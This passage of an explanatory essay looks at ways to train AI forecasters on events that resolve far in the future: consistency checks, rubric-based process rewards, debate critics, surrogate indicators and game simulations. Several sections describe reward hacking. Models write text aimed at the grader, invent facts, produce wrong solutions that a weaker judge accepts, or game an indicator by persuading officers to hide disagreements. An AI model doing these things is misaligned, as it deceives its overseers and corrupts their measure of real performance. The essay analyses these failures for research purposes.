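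The typical profit from negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found that a collapsed model either answered 50% to everything or gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but had no connection to the truth.

Dragonevskiy then added a Brier score for the statements the trader bet on, wherever the truth was known. Eight of ten runs were stable, and the typical profit from negations fell to 0.0015. Accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for models trained without the trader or the Brier score.

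The Brier score alone more than halved the profit from negations but did not reduce contradictions between the two languages. The trader's penalty reduced those contradictions by about two-thirds. One of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed under the same settings, but in a small follow-up, different settings avoided the collapse.

The first version of the training already included questions with known answers, and half the runs still collapsed. The fix was to score the statements the trader used, which isn't possible for events in 2045. Paleka and colleagues suggest an opponent that searches for contradictions, but this wouldn't solve the problem either, because the opponent can't profit from a model that consistently gives every disaster 0%.

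### Combining consistency with outcomes

Consistency can still spread information from questions with answers to questions without them. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) taught a language model to imitate 100 biased coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. They told the model the true chance for 50 coins. For the other 50, it learned only to produce realistic sequences of flips and couldn't reliably state the chance of heads.

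They then trained the model on 40 of those other coins, rewarding it when the chance it stated predicted its own flips. On the ten coins held out of this training, the match between stated chances and flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A model trained directly on the true chances for the 40 coins reached 0.62.

This worked because the flips already contained real information, and the researchers adjusted only the stated probabilities to fit them. If training had also changed the flips, the two could have agreed on a wrong number.

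The equivalent for forecasting would be to train short-range forecasts on outcomes and use consistency to adjust only the long-range ones. Suppose a model has learned from outcomes that a country has a 2% chance of a coup in the next year. The deadline rule then requires only that its forecast for a coup in the next ten years be somewhere between 2% and 100%.

Forecasts for each later year would narrow the range of consistent ten-year forecasts. A 2% risk every year requires a ten-year forecast of 18%, while a 2% risk in the first year and 0.5% in each later year requires 6% (author's calculations). Both sets of forecasts are consistent, and nobody can tell from the first year's outcomes which later risk is right. The separate yearly forecasts that Lehmann prefers have the same problem.

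## Grading the reasoning before the outcome is known

If two models each give internally consistent forecasts but disagree about the risk of a coup ten years from now, a trainer can compare their reasons and reward the reasoning directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes outcome rewards, which score only the final answer, from process rewards, which score the steps leading to it. Process rewards give more feedback per attempt, but models can exploit them more easily if the trainer specifies them badly.

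A trainer can compute a process reward as soon as the model finishes writing its forecast. The trainer can therefore use questions that are still open, in principle even questions about 2045, and no web search can leak their answers.

### A rubric with five parts

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter forecaster called DeepForecaster this way. The model searches the web and decides when to update a notebook with its current probabilities, evidence, past searches and what to look up next. After each update, the software deletes the raw search results, and the model continues with only the question and the notebook. Each stretch of work between updates is a segment, and a typical forecast has about five.

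Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades the segments without knowing the outcome. Its instructions forbid it to make a forecast of its own.

| Part | What earns points |
|---|---|
| Search | Looking for facts that could change the forecast, and stopping when searches add nothing new |
| Evidence | Using identifiable, current and relevant sources, and not counting repeated reports as independent |
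| Inference | Separating facts from assumptions, considering other scenarios, and explaining how present conditions could lead to the outcome |
| Probability | Starting from a base rate, market price or set of scenarios, and changing the forecast in proportion to new evidence |
| History | Keeping an accurate notebook that preserves conflicting evidence and helps with the next segment |

Each part has three criteria, worth 0, 1 or 2 points each. The score *U* is the total divided by the maximum of 30. A segment with 5 points for search, 4 for evidence, 4 for inference, 3 for probability and 6 for history therefore scores 22/30, or 0.73. If there is no notebook yet, the grader leaves out the history part. The reward is

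*r* = *U* if the grader finds no serious violation, and −1 if it finds one.

Serious violations are inventing facts, distorting the notebook, forecasting the wrong event or period, using a leaked outcome, and giving invalid probabilities. If an invented fact would raise a segment's score from 0.7 to 0.9, inventing it improves the expected score only when the grader catches fewer than about one in ten inventions (author's calculation). But an invention that the grader misses once may never be penalized, because the grader has to accept the inherited notebook as valid context.

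Each segment's reward trains only the words in that segment. A good search and a misread article can therefore get different rewards if they are in different segments, which outcome training doesn't allow.

The forecast affects the reward only through its justification. A model that gives a disaster a 0.1% chance gets the same reward as one that gives it 1% if the grader finds their reasons equally good. Grading the reasoning could still help with rare events. One point on one criterion changes the reward by 0.033. That is about 400 times as much as the expected Brier score worsens when a model forecasts 0.1% and the correct probability is 1% (author's calculation). A grader who notices that the model ignored a known base rate can therefore correct it much more strongly than outcomes would.

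### What the rubric training achieved

Chai and colleagues first fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.6, on examples of forecasting with a notebook. They then trained it with the rubric reward on 680 questions, once with GRPO and once with PPO. The table shows Brier scores on later questions.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, untrained and without a notebook | 0.198 | 0.221 |
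| Fine-tuned to use the notebook | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Then trained on the rubric with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Then trained on the rubric with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| GPT-5.5, without a notebook | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 |

The PPO model beat much larger models on both sets, but not the market. On Polymarket, about four-fifths of its improvement came before the rubric training. The remaining 0.015 could be luck. If two models' scores on the same question typically differ by 0.15, the standard error over 126 questions is 0.013 (author's calculations). The improvement of 0.041 on ForecastBench is harder to attribute to luck. On a third benchmark, FutureX, which scored only the chosen answers, PPO did not improve on fine-tuning, but GRPO did.

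The comparison leaves out a model trained on the outcomes of the same questions, so it can't show whether a model learns more from the rubric than it would from outcomes. It also gives little evidence about rare events. All 26 of the PPO model's Polymarket forecasts with at least 90% confidence picked the right side, but a forecaster who was right on 95% of such forecasts would also get all 26 right about a quarter of the time (author's calculation).

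The questions were also very short-range. The Polymarket events were due to resolve the day after the team selected them, and the ForecastBench questions resolved within about two and a half weeks. The training questions the team generated had horizons of three to seven days.

Some of the improvement may come from using market prices better, since the rubric allows a forecast to start from a price. In one example, the GRPO model first gave a 4% chance that someone would say "leprechaun" in a television episode. After finding that a central character was half-leprechaun and that the market price for Yes was high, it raised its forecast to 95%. Finding the detail about the character was good research, but following the price only copied the crowd.

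### When flawed reasoning predicts just as well

Part of the case for the rubric comes from 150 rollouts by existing AI agents on 30 live Polymarket questions. Chai and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand and found errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. Rollouts with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as rollouts without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal faulty reasoning. But the same result could mean that better reasoning doesn't improve forecasts, in which case there would be little point in rewarding it.

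The sample is too small to distinguish between these explanations. If half the rollouts contained errors and 70% of all forecasts were right, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 7 to 17 percentage points, depending on how similar the rollouts on each question were (author's calculations). Rollouts with sound reasoning could have been ten points more accurate without the difference being detected.

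Accuracy is also a crude measure because it ignores how confident a forecast was. Rubric training with PPO left accuracy on Polymarket almost unchanged, at 77.0% compared with 77.8%, while the Brier score improved. Reasoning errors may therefore affect a model's confidence more than which outcome it picks. Alternatively, the errors may have done little harm here because the models could rely on market prices, in which case the same errors might do much more harm on a question about 2045.

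*WorldReasoner* also found only a loose connection between a forecast's reasoning and its accuracy. After each question resolved, its software reconstructed the events that had led to the outcome. When models searched for news and also drew a diagram of causes, 62.6% of the sources behind correct forecasts matched those in the reconstruction, compared with 48.0% for incorrect forecasts. Without the diagram, the figures were 63.7% and 61.5%. Human reviewers accepted only 68% of the reconstructed events they checked, and a reconstruction can't be built until the outcome is known.

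### Less noise, if the rubric is right

Chai and colleagues prove that grading segments can reduce the noise that comes from single outcomes. Let *V* be the final reward that the model can expect, given everything it has found so far. The ideal score for a segment is the change in *V*:

*r*\* = *V* after the segment − *V* before it.

If the rubric gives exactly this score, each segment's average update is the same as under outcome training, but the variance is lower because luck in later segments and in the event itself no longer affects the update.

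The actual rubric's grades can differ from the ideal score. In the earlier ceasefire example, successful talks raise the chance of a ceasefire from 10% to 42%, and failed talks lower it to 2%. Suppose the model searches for news of the talks. With a Brier reward, the ideal score for the search is −0.18 after good news and +0.04 after bad news, because good news makes the outcome harder to predict (author's calculations). The rubric would give the search the same grade in both cases, since it was equally sensible. That may be a better thing to teach the model, but it means the theorem doesn't describe the reward that trained DeepForecaster.

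The proof extends to imperfect rubrics, which still help if their errors are small compared with the noise they remove. But a systematic error in the rubric, like one in market prices, doesn't average out. If this error is a fifth as large as the noise from one outcome, outcomes become the better guide after about 25 comparable, independent questions (author's calculation). To measure the error, a trainer needs to know how much each piece of reasoning improved the final score on average, which requires outcomes. Questions about 2045 have no outcomes yet, so the trainer can only assume that the rubric is right.

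### Writing for the grader

A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. Xu and colleagues warn that a coherent explanation need not be faithful, and that unfaithful explanations are especially hard to detect before the outcome is known. A model could take its forecast from a market price, then add a base rate and a counterargument that had no influence on the forecast.

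The grader is instructed not to reward length or phrases borrowed from the rubric, but responses still grew by 14% with PPO and 24% with GRPO. The added length could reflect more thorough work, more text aimed at the grader, or both. Although the GRPO model was trained with a reward for justified updates, its average confidence on ForecastBench rose from 69.8% to 74.9% between its first and last notebook entries, while its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183.

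The rubric also favours one school of forecasting. It rewards explicit alternatives, proportionate updates and a causal explanation of how the event could happen. A model that gives a coup a 2% chance because coups have happened in 2% of similar cases could lose points for inference, although the rubric accepts base rates in its probability part. Adding a plausible but useless story about current politics might win those points back. The preference for recent, direct evidence suits a question about next week's unemployment figures better than one about 2045. If several developers used the same rubric, their models would share its weaknesses.

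Graders do better when they have something to compare the work with. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training coding agents, treats grading an agent's self-checking without a reference as unreliable and gives the grader a correct solution where one exists. The closest equivalent for a forecast is the outcome, but a grader who knows the outcome may favour whichever argument pointed towards it, even if that argument was right only by luck.

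### Graders weaker than the forecaster

GLM-5.2 was probably a worse forecaster than the model it graded. It scored 0.174 on the Polymarket questions, compared with 0.162 for the fine-tuned model before any rubric training, though GLM-5.2 had to forecast without a notebook. A weaker grader can still spot an invented source, but it may not recognise a good argument it could not have made.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, basing the reward on a smaller, weaker model's opinion of each solution instead of the correct answer. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the smaller model accepted. The researchers could see the peak because they had the correct answers. Someone training on forecasts for 2045 would see only the rising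 reward and wouldn't know when to stop.

### Adding a critic

In the simplest form of debate, one model proposes an answer, a critic attacks it, and a judge decides. Kenton and colleagues trained one model in both roles, giving the critic a reward of 1 − *r* when the proposer got *r*. The judge stayed reliable for longer with the critic, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when training on correct answers. This worked only with a word limit. In early runs without one, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured length.

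*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models, each a critic and a judge, on programming and logic problems, without training them. The critic helped the judge in three pairs. In those, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit. With a forecast, a judge could check whether an article says that Russia ruled out concessions, but would find it much harder to check whether this makes a ceasefire 3% or 10% likely. Debate may therefore catch misquoted evidence more often than badly chosen probabilities.

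In experiments on factual claims, debate has made human judges more accurate but has had mixed effects on AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges assessed claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above guessing, while advice from a single AI did not help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate made people more accurate and better calibrated about COVID-19 claims than a single adviser did.

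Other researchers have let models discuss real forecasts, but without using a judge or training on the result. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and then revise their own. When the models came from three companies and had the same information, the group's logarithmic score improved by 0.020, or about 4% (p = 0.017). Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, report that discussion between three different small models also improved forecasts of the 2026 football World Cup. In their tests on other tasks, copies of the same model again did not benefit from discussion.

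Differences in evidence may matter too. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with identical evidence tend to follow one another, and that most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when no agent had private information. Schneider and Schramm saw no extra benefit from dividing up the information, but the information itself didn't improve their forecasts. A critic of forecasts would probably work best if it were a different model from the forecaster and had its own sources. In the mathematics experiment, the critic and the proposer were the same model.

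### Testing a rubric on questions that resolve

A trainer can test whether a rubric rewards useful reasoning by applying it to reasoning about questions that will soon resolve. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with 55,463 explanations that people wrote for a US intelligence forecasting tournament, in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. GPT-4o scored each explanation for sixty patterns, such as statistical reasoning and confirmation bias. The researchers then combined the scores, weighting each pattern by how well it predicted accuracy.

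The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. Single outcomes are so noisy that the first figure would be low even for a good rubric. The score was also much better at identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones. Accuracy rose steeply across the lowest-scoring third of explanations and then changed little. This suggests using a rubric mainly to penalize serious mistakes, as DeepForecaster's −1 does, and caring less about whether a decent explanation scores 0.8 or 0.9.

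On the same subset of explanations, human ratings correlated less with the accuracy of single forecasts (0.07) than the combined score did (0.23). Raters strongly favoured longer explanations, although length had almost no relation to forecast accuracy.

Testing can also show that a rubric rewards or penalises the wrong things. Karvetski and colleagues predicted which patterns would go with good forecasting, and they were right about 34 of the 36 that had clear effects on forecasters' accuracy. But they expected "wallowing in uncertainty" to be harmful, and it went with better forecasts. Only 19 of the 50 patterns common enough to analyse received any weight in predicting single forecasts. DeepForecaster's rubric weights its five parts equally and has not had a comparable test.

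A trainer could grade several rollouts on each open question, wait for the outcomes, and drop any criterion that doesn't correlate with better forecast scores. The trainer would need to repeat this test during training. The people in the tournament weren't trying to earn high grades from GPT-4o, and the link between grades and accuracy may weaken once training rewards the grades, as with consistency checks.

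This is practical for ordinary questions, where detecting a correlation of 0.19 takes about 215 independent forecasts. Rare events require many more. If flawed reasoning leads a model to answer 0.1% for events that have a 1% chance, showing that its Brier scores are worse than those of correct forecasts takes roughly 3,800 independent questions (author's calculations, for an 80% chance of a significant result). The data also contain too few examples of some of the most relevant methods. Breaking a problem into parts that can be estimated separately, a common way to approach risks with no track record, appeared in fewer than 1% of the tournament explanations, so the researchers had to leave it out of their analysis.

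## Using outcomes that arrive sooner

Trainers have to validate both rubrics and consistency checks on questions that resolve, so they still need outcomes. They can get more training signal from the events that do resolve, score the model on events that tend to precede the distant one, or run simulations that cover a decade in a fraction of a second. These all provide real outcomes, but for different questions from the ones people want answered.

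### Several forecasts of one event

In most of the training described so far, the model forecasts each event once. *AlphaBet* has the model forecast the same event on several dates, using only news published by each date, and scores every forecast against the eventual outcome. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, which gave them 3,965 combinations of event and date. On 230 later events, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, on the paper's scale from 0 to 2. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771.

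In a control run with the same events but only one date for each, the score fell to 0.668, so the extra dates account for about 40% of the improvement. They helped early forecasts most. The gain over the control was 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before an event settled and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The model mostly learned to turn evidence into probabilities. When several models forecast from identical sets of articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, while the articles it had found improved other models' forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016.

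Forecasts of an event made on four dates still share one outcome, however. If ceasefire talks fail only because one negotiator fell ill, that accident affects the score of every forecast of the ceasefire. Suppose the luck in any two forecasts of the same event has a correlation of 0.8. The 3,965 forecasts then provide about as much information on how often such events happen as 1,200 independent ones would (author's calculation). Because forecasts of the same event share an outcome, the researchers resampled whole events when they calculated their confidence intervals on this test. The shortage is obvious with rare events, since only about ten of 1,028 events with a 1% chance would happen, however often the model revisits the questions.

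The extra dates let the model see the same question with hardly any news and again with a great deal, so it can learn how much each new report should change its forecast. The control doesn't show whether four dates on one event teach as much as four different events would. The forecast dates all fell within seven months, so no one has yet used the method to train a model to forecast years ahead.

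### Indicators that stand in for the outcome

Economists have a similar problem when they evaluate a job-training programme that is supposed to raise people's earnings for decades. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into a prediction of the late one. The name comes from medicine, where, as Athey and colleagues note in the 2025 version of the paper, researchers may use tumour size as a surrogate for mortality. The method has three steps:

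1. In old data that contain both, estimate how the long-run outcome depends on the early indicators.
2. Measure the same indicators in the new programme and use that relationship to predict each person's long-run outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Compare the average index of people who took part with that of people who didn't.

In data from a Californian job-training experiment, Athey and colleagues found that employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the training's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35% smaller than when the effect was estimated directly from nine years of employment data.

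According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), the method requires a sound experiment and an outcome that is independent of the action once the indicators and people's earlier characteristics are known. This means the programme can affect the long-run outcome only through the indicators. A certificate that starts to help people only after ten years would break this condition. The relationship between indicators and outcome must also be the same in the new data as in the old.

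A trainer could use such an index as the label for a forecast that won't resolve for years. Suppose 40% of countries whose army splits into factions have historically had a coup within ten years, compared with 5% of other countries. After one year, the trainer checks whether the army has split and scores the model's ten-year forecast against 40% or 5%. Now suppose a country's army has a 50% chance of splitting and its ruler is dying, which raises the two coup risks to 60% and 20%. The right forecast is 40%, but the labels average 22.5%, so the model gets the highest average score by reporting 22.5% (author's calculations, invented numbers). The model therefore learns to ignore the ruler's health except where it affects the chance of a split. Adding the ruler's health to the index would solve this, if there are enough past cases to estimate its effect.

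A model that can act on the world could satisfy the indicators without changing the outcome. If the trainer rewarded it for lowering a country's score on the coup-risk index, it might do so by persuading officers to hide their disagreements. Companies face a milder version of this problem. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), based on experiments at Netflix, names novelty, fatigue and clickbait as reasons short-term and long-term effects differ. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how the two can have opposite signs. A change might greatly increase viewing among loyal customers and slightly reduce it among those about to leave, so total viewing rises but more people cancel.

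Even so, a good index can be much better than the raw indicators. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue a company actually earned over 18 months. A policy that maximised revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. The Netflix paper also concluded that faster tests with an index were worth the loss in reliability.

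But these companies could compare the indicators with the eventual outcome many times. Nobody can do that for nuclear war or human extinction, so researchers have to rely on judgement. Karger and colleagues suggest clusters of early-warning signs that experts consider closely related to the long-run risk but not to one another. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) presents an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, which worked with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists. The ultimate question is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Forecasters answer it along with the four near-term questions that the study found most informative, and give the probability of the catastrophe if each indicator happens and if it doesn't.

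Suppose a forecaster gives an indicator a 20% chance of occurring, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it occurs and 1% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 2.8%. If the forecaster sees near-term outcomes and raises the indicator's chance to 30%, the overall risk rises to 3.7% (author's calculations). Near-term outcomes can correct the 20% estimate, but they don't test the 10% and 1% estimates, which have most of the effect on the overall risk.

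### Breaking an event into steps

A longer chain works the same way. The steps' probabilities multiply, by the conditional rule from the consistency checks. If each of five steps has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the event has a 0.24% chance. People find 30% easier to judge than 0.24%, and scoring rules are more sensitive to errors around 30%.

The errors multiply, though. A forecaster who overestimates every step by a fifth, saying 36% instead of 30%, gets 0.60%, about 2.5 times the right answer (1.2⁵ = 2.49). Underestimating every step by a fifth gives 0.08%, a third of the right answer. Each step's expected Brier score is worse by only 0.0036, so none of the five mistakes would look serious. Random errors, unlike consistent overestimates or underestimates, partly cancel and would typically leave the product wrong by a factor of about 1.5 (author's calculations).

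A chain can also go wrong if the forecaster forgets that each step is conditional on the previous ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It put the chance at 7%, explaining that the biology, the developers' timeline, public adoption and measurement would all have to work out. Multiplying four such requirements at 50% each gives 6%. But a treatment that worked very well would also be easier to sell, and its effect would be easier to measure. If the first step stayed at 50% but each later step had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the result would be 26% (author's calculations, invented numbers). A second AI forecaster answered 8.8% and a human superforecaster 5–10%. Their agreement is some reassurance, but all three may have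 reasoned in the same way, and the outcome is 14 years off.

Decomposition doesn't create training data for the last steps either. In the five-step example, the fifth question can be scored only if the first four steps have happened, which is in 0.8% of cases. Decomposition helps when a trainer can get data on the later steps from other cases, such as mutinies in countries where no coup followed.

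According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute also found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden leap, and think the systems still trail top superforecasters. They also suggested building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which no human team would work through. At $8 each, the cost of FutureSearch's forecast, forecasting all of them would cost about $8,200 (author's calculation).

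### Worlds that researchers can replay

The institute's *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) addresses several of these problems using the game *Freeciv*. The researchers had the computer play eight games among five civilizations up to turn 60 and saved them. They then continued each saved game 1,000 times, with different random numbers, up to turn 210. If a city falls in 20 of the 1,000 continuations, its true probability of falling is about 2%. A forecaster reads a report of the game at turn 60, and the researchers score the forecast against that 2% instead of a single Yes or No.

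This removes nearly all the noise that makes rare events hard to train on. A thousand continuations still estimate the probability of a 1% event only to within about a third of its value, but running more takes little computing time. In *Micropolis*, an open-source version of *SimCity* that the researchers also used, simulating ten game years takes about 0.11 seconds on one processor core. Doing so 100,000 times would take about three hours and produce about a hundred examples of a one-in-a-thousand event (author's calculations).

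The researchers tested 24 language models, without training them, on questions about events with a true probability of up to 5%.

| | *Micropolis* | *Freeciv* |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-event questions | 940 | 300 |
| Average true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Average forecast, lowest to highest model | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
| Models that beat the base rate from other cities or games | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

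Every model overestimated the rare events, partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. If a forecaster can't tell rare events from common ones, their forecasts will look too high on any set selected for being rare and too low on the rest. In *Freeciv*, the models' forecasts were too low on questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, and correlated only weakly with the truth (0.19). But most models in *Freeciv* also failed to beat the base rate, which was chosen without knowledge of the answers. In *Micropolis*, more capable models overestimated less.

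Lee and colleagues also tested conditional forecasts by revealing one true fact about a game's future and asking the question again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. Most of the error was already in the original forecasts. The models' average penalty after the update was 0.119, while someone who knew the true probability before the fact was revealed, and then ignored the fact, would have had a penalty of 0.015.

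Researchers can change a saved game, so they can also ask what an action causes. An earlier *ForecastBench-Sim* paper (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) piloted this by switching one civilization's government to a republic. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was worse on questions about the altered game (0.360) than on ordinary questions (0.169). It scored 0.165 when the questions had conditional wording but the game was unchanged, so the wording alone did not cause the difference, though the altered games may simply have been harder to predict. Models did better with a simulated epidemic, where all 23 that answered every question forecast infections after a vaccination campaign better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But without vaccination, only 7 of 24 beat textbook epidemic equations that used the same report.

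Lee and colleagues think such worlds are promising for reinforcement learning, but no one has tested whether the skill transfers to real events. The *Freeciv* civilizations follow fixed rules, whereas a real government may change its strategy when it sees what its rivals are doing. The report leaves out much of the saved game, so even an ideal forecaster couldn't match the true probabilities exactly. The models' original training data probably also included text about these games. A simulation contains only the disasters its programmers put in, at the rates they chose. Training on it could teach a model how often planes crash in *Micropolis*, which is useless elsewhere, along with a way of reasoning about 1% risks that might be useful outside the game.

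The researchers do report one error that appears in both the simulation and real data. An outcome should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile a quarter of the time. Outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time in *Freeciv* forecasts made 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time in 20-week-ahead forecasts of US measles cases from 1928 to 1962. This suggests that a simulation can reveal weaknesses that also affect real forecasts, but it doesn't show that training in a simulation would fix them.

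### How accuracy changes with the horizon

Direct evidence about long-range forecasting is scarce even for people. Open Philanthropy points out that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score, and that the statistics needed to check them may no longer exist. The best study, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), is small. It scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Participants judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change.

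| Topic | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Increase per year of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

Specialists did clearly better than generalists on proliferation and no better on borders. Much of the increase in the last column comes from more of the events having happened by then, rather than from a loss of skill. Of the 42 proliferation questions, one had come true after five years and five had after 25. The Brier score of a forecaster who knew only those rates would have worsened by 0.08 over the 20 years, about twice as much as the participants' did (author's calculation). *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that at 25 years, specialists still ranked the countries that went nuclear above the others almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 where 0.5 is chance. Generalists scored 0.89.

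This is encouraging for slow-moving subjects, but the five events all came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose topics where they thought forecasters had a reasonable chance of success. Participants had to answer in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the study can't show whether anyone could tell a 1% risk from a 4% one. The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons over the next 100 years, a question that resolves in 2097.

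The longest controlled tests of language models' forecasts come from the game *Freeciv*. In the earlier study, nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. Their error on numerical forecasts, such as the size of a treasury, grew almost fivefold.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made better numerical forecasts over short horizons but worse ones over long horizons, so a trainer who selects models on short questions may choose worse long-range forecasters. In *Freeciv* games, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210. In real measles data, it was 0.64 at two weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks. Capable models detect exponential growth and extend the curve, which works until the growth stops. When forecasting Brazilian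 prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. Yes-or-no questions about the *Freeciv* games did not reveal the problem, because the Brier score penalises a forecast on the wrong side of a threshold no more for missing by a factor of a million than for missing narrowly.

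The later *Freeciv* study didn't find this reversal. More capable models made better numerical forecasts at every horizon tested, but the longest horizon was 150 turns, and the study scored forecasts against 1,000 continuations instead of one. It also found that upper estimates are usually too low, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that capable models set them too high. Both could be true if the estimates are slightly too low in most cases and far too high in a few, but neither study establishes that.

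### Forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term geopolitical questions, so their forecasts of AI test whether that skill carries over. Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem is one example. Todd gives others. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium ones, but AI did so in September 2026.

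Most of the forecasts Todd scored looked less than two years ahead, so the horizon alone can't explain the misses. The subject was also different. Todd's explanation is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that forecasters often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Expecting a return to normal works well in most of politics, but it was wrong in this case.

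Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a problem, and they could be right. Forecasts about AI tend to be wrong together, so if the fast trend happened, forecasters who had correctly given it a 30% chance would seem to have underestimated progress on nearly every question, even though they made no mistake. That explains one bad year better than several. Three in a row would be more likely than the 3% implied by treating the years as independent (author's calculations), because a fast trend that has lasted a year is likely to last another.

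Some forecasts have held up well. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's forecasts improved once they followed the faster trend. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts. Outcomes fell outside their 90% ranges only once, when AI failed to master the video game *Angry Birds*. The article calls this mind-boggling, but explains that a second survey made the result much less impressive.

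*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that some people forecast AI capabilities very well just by taking steep trend lines seriously, so the subject was predictable with the right method. But in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario by one of these forecasters, most of the technical predictions held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not. Claude also got Brazilian prices wrong by extending a steep curve.
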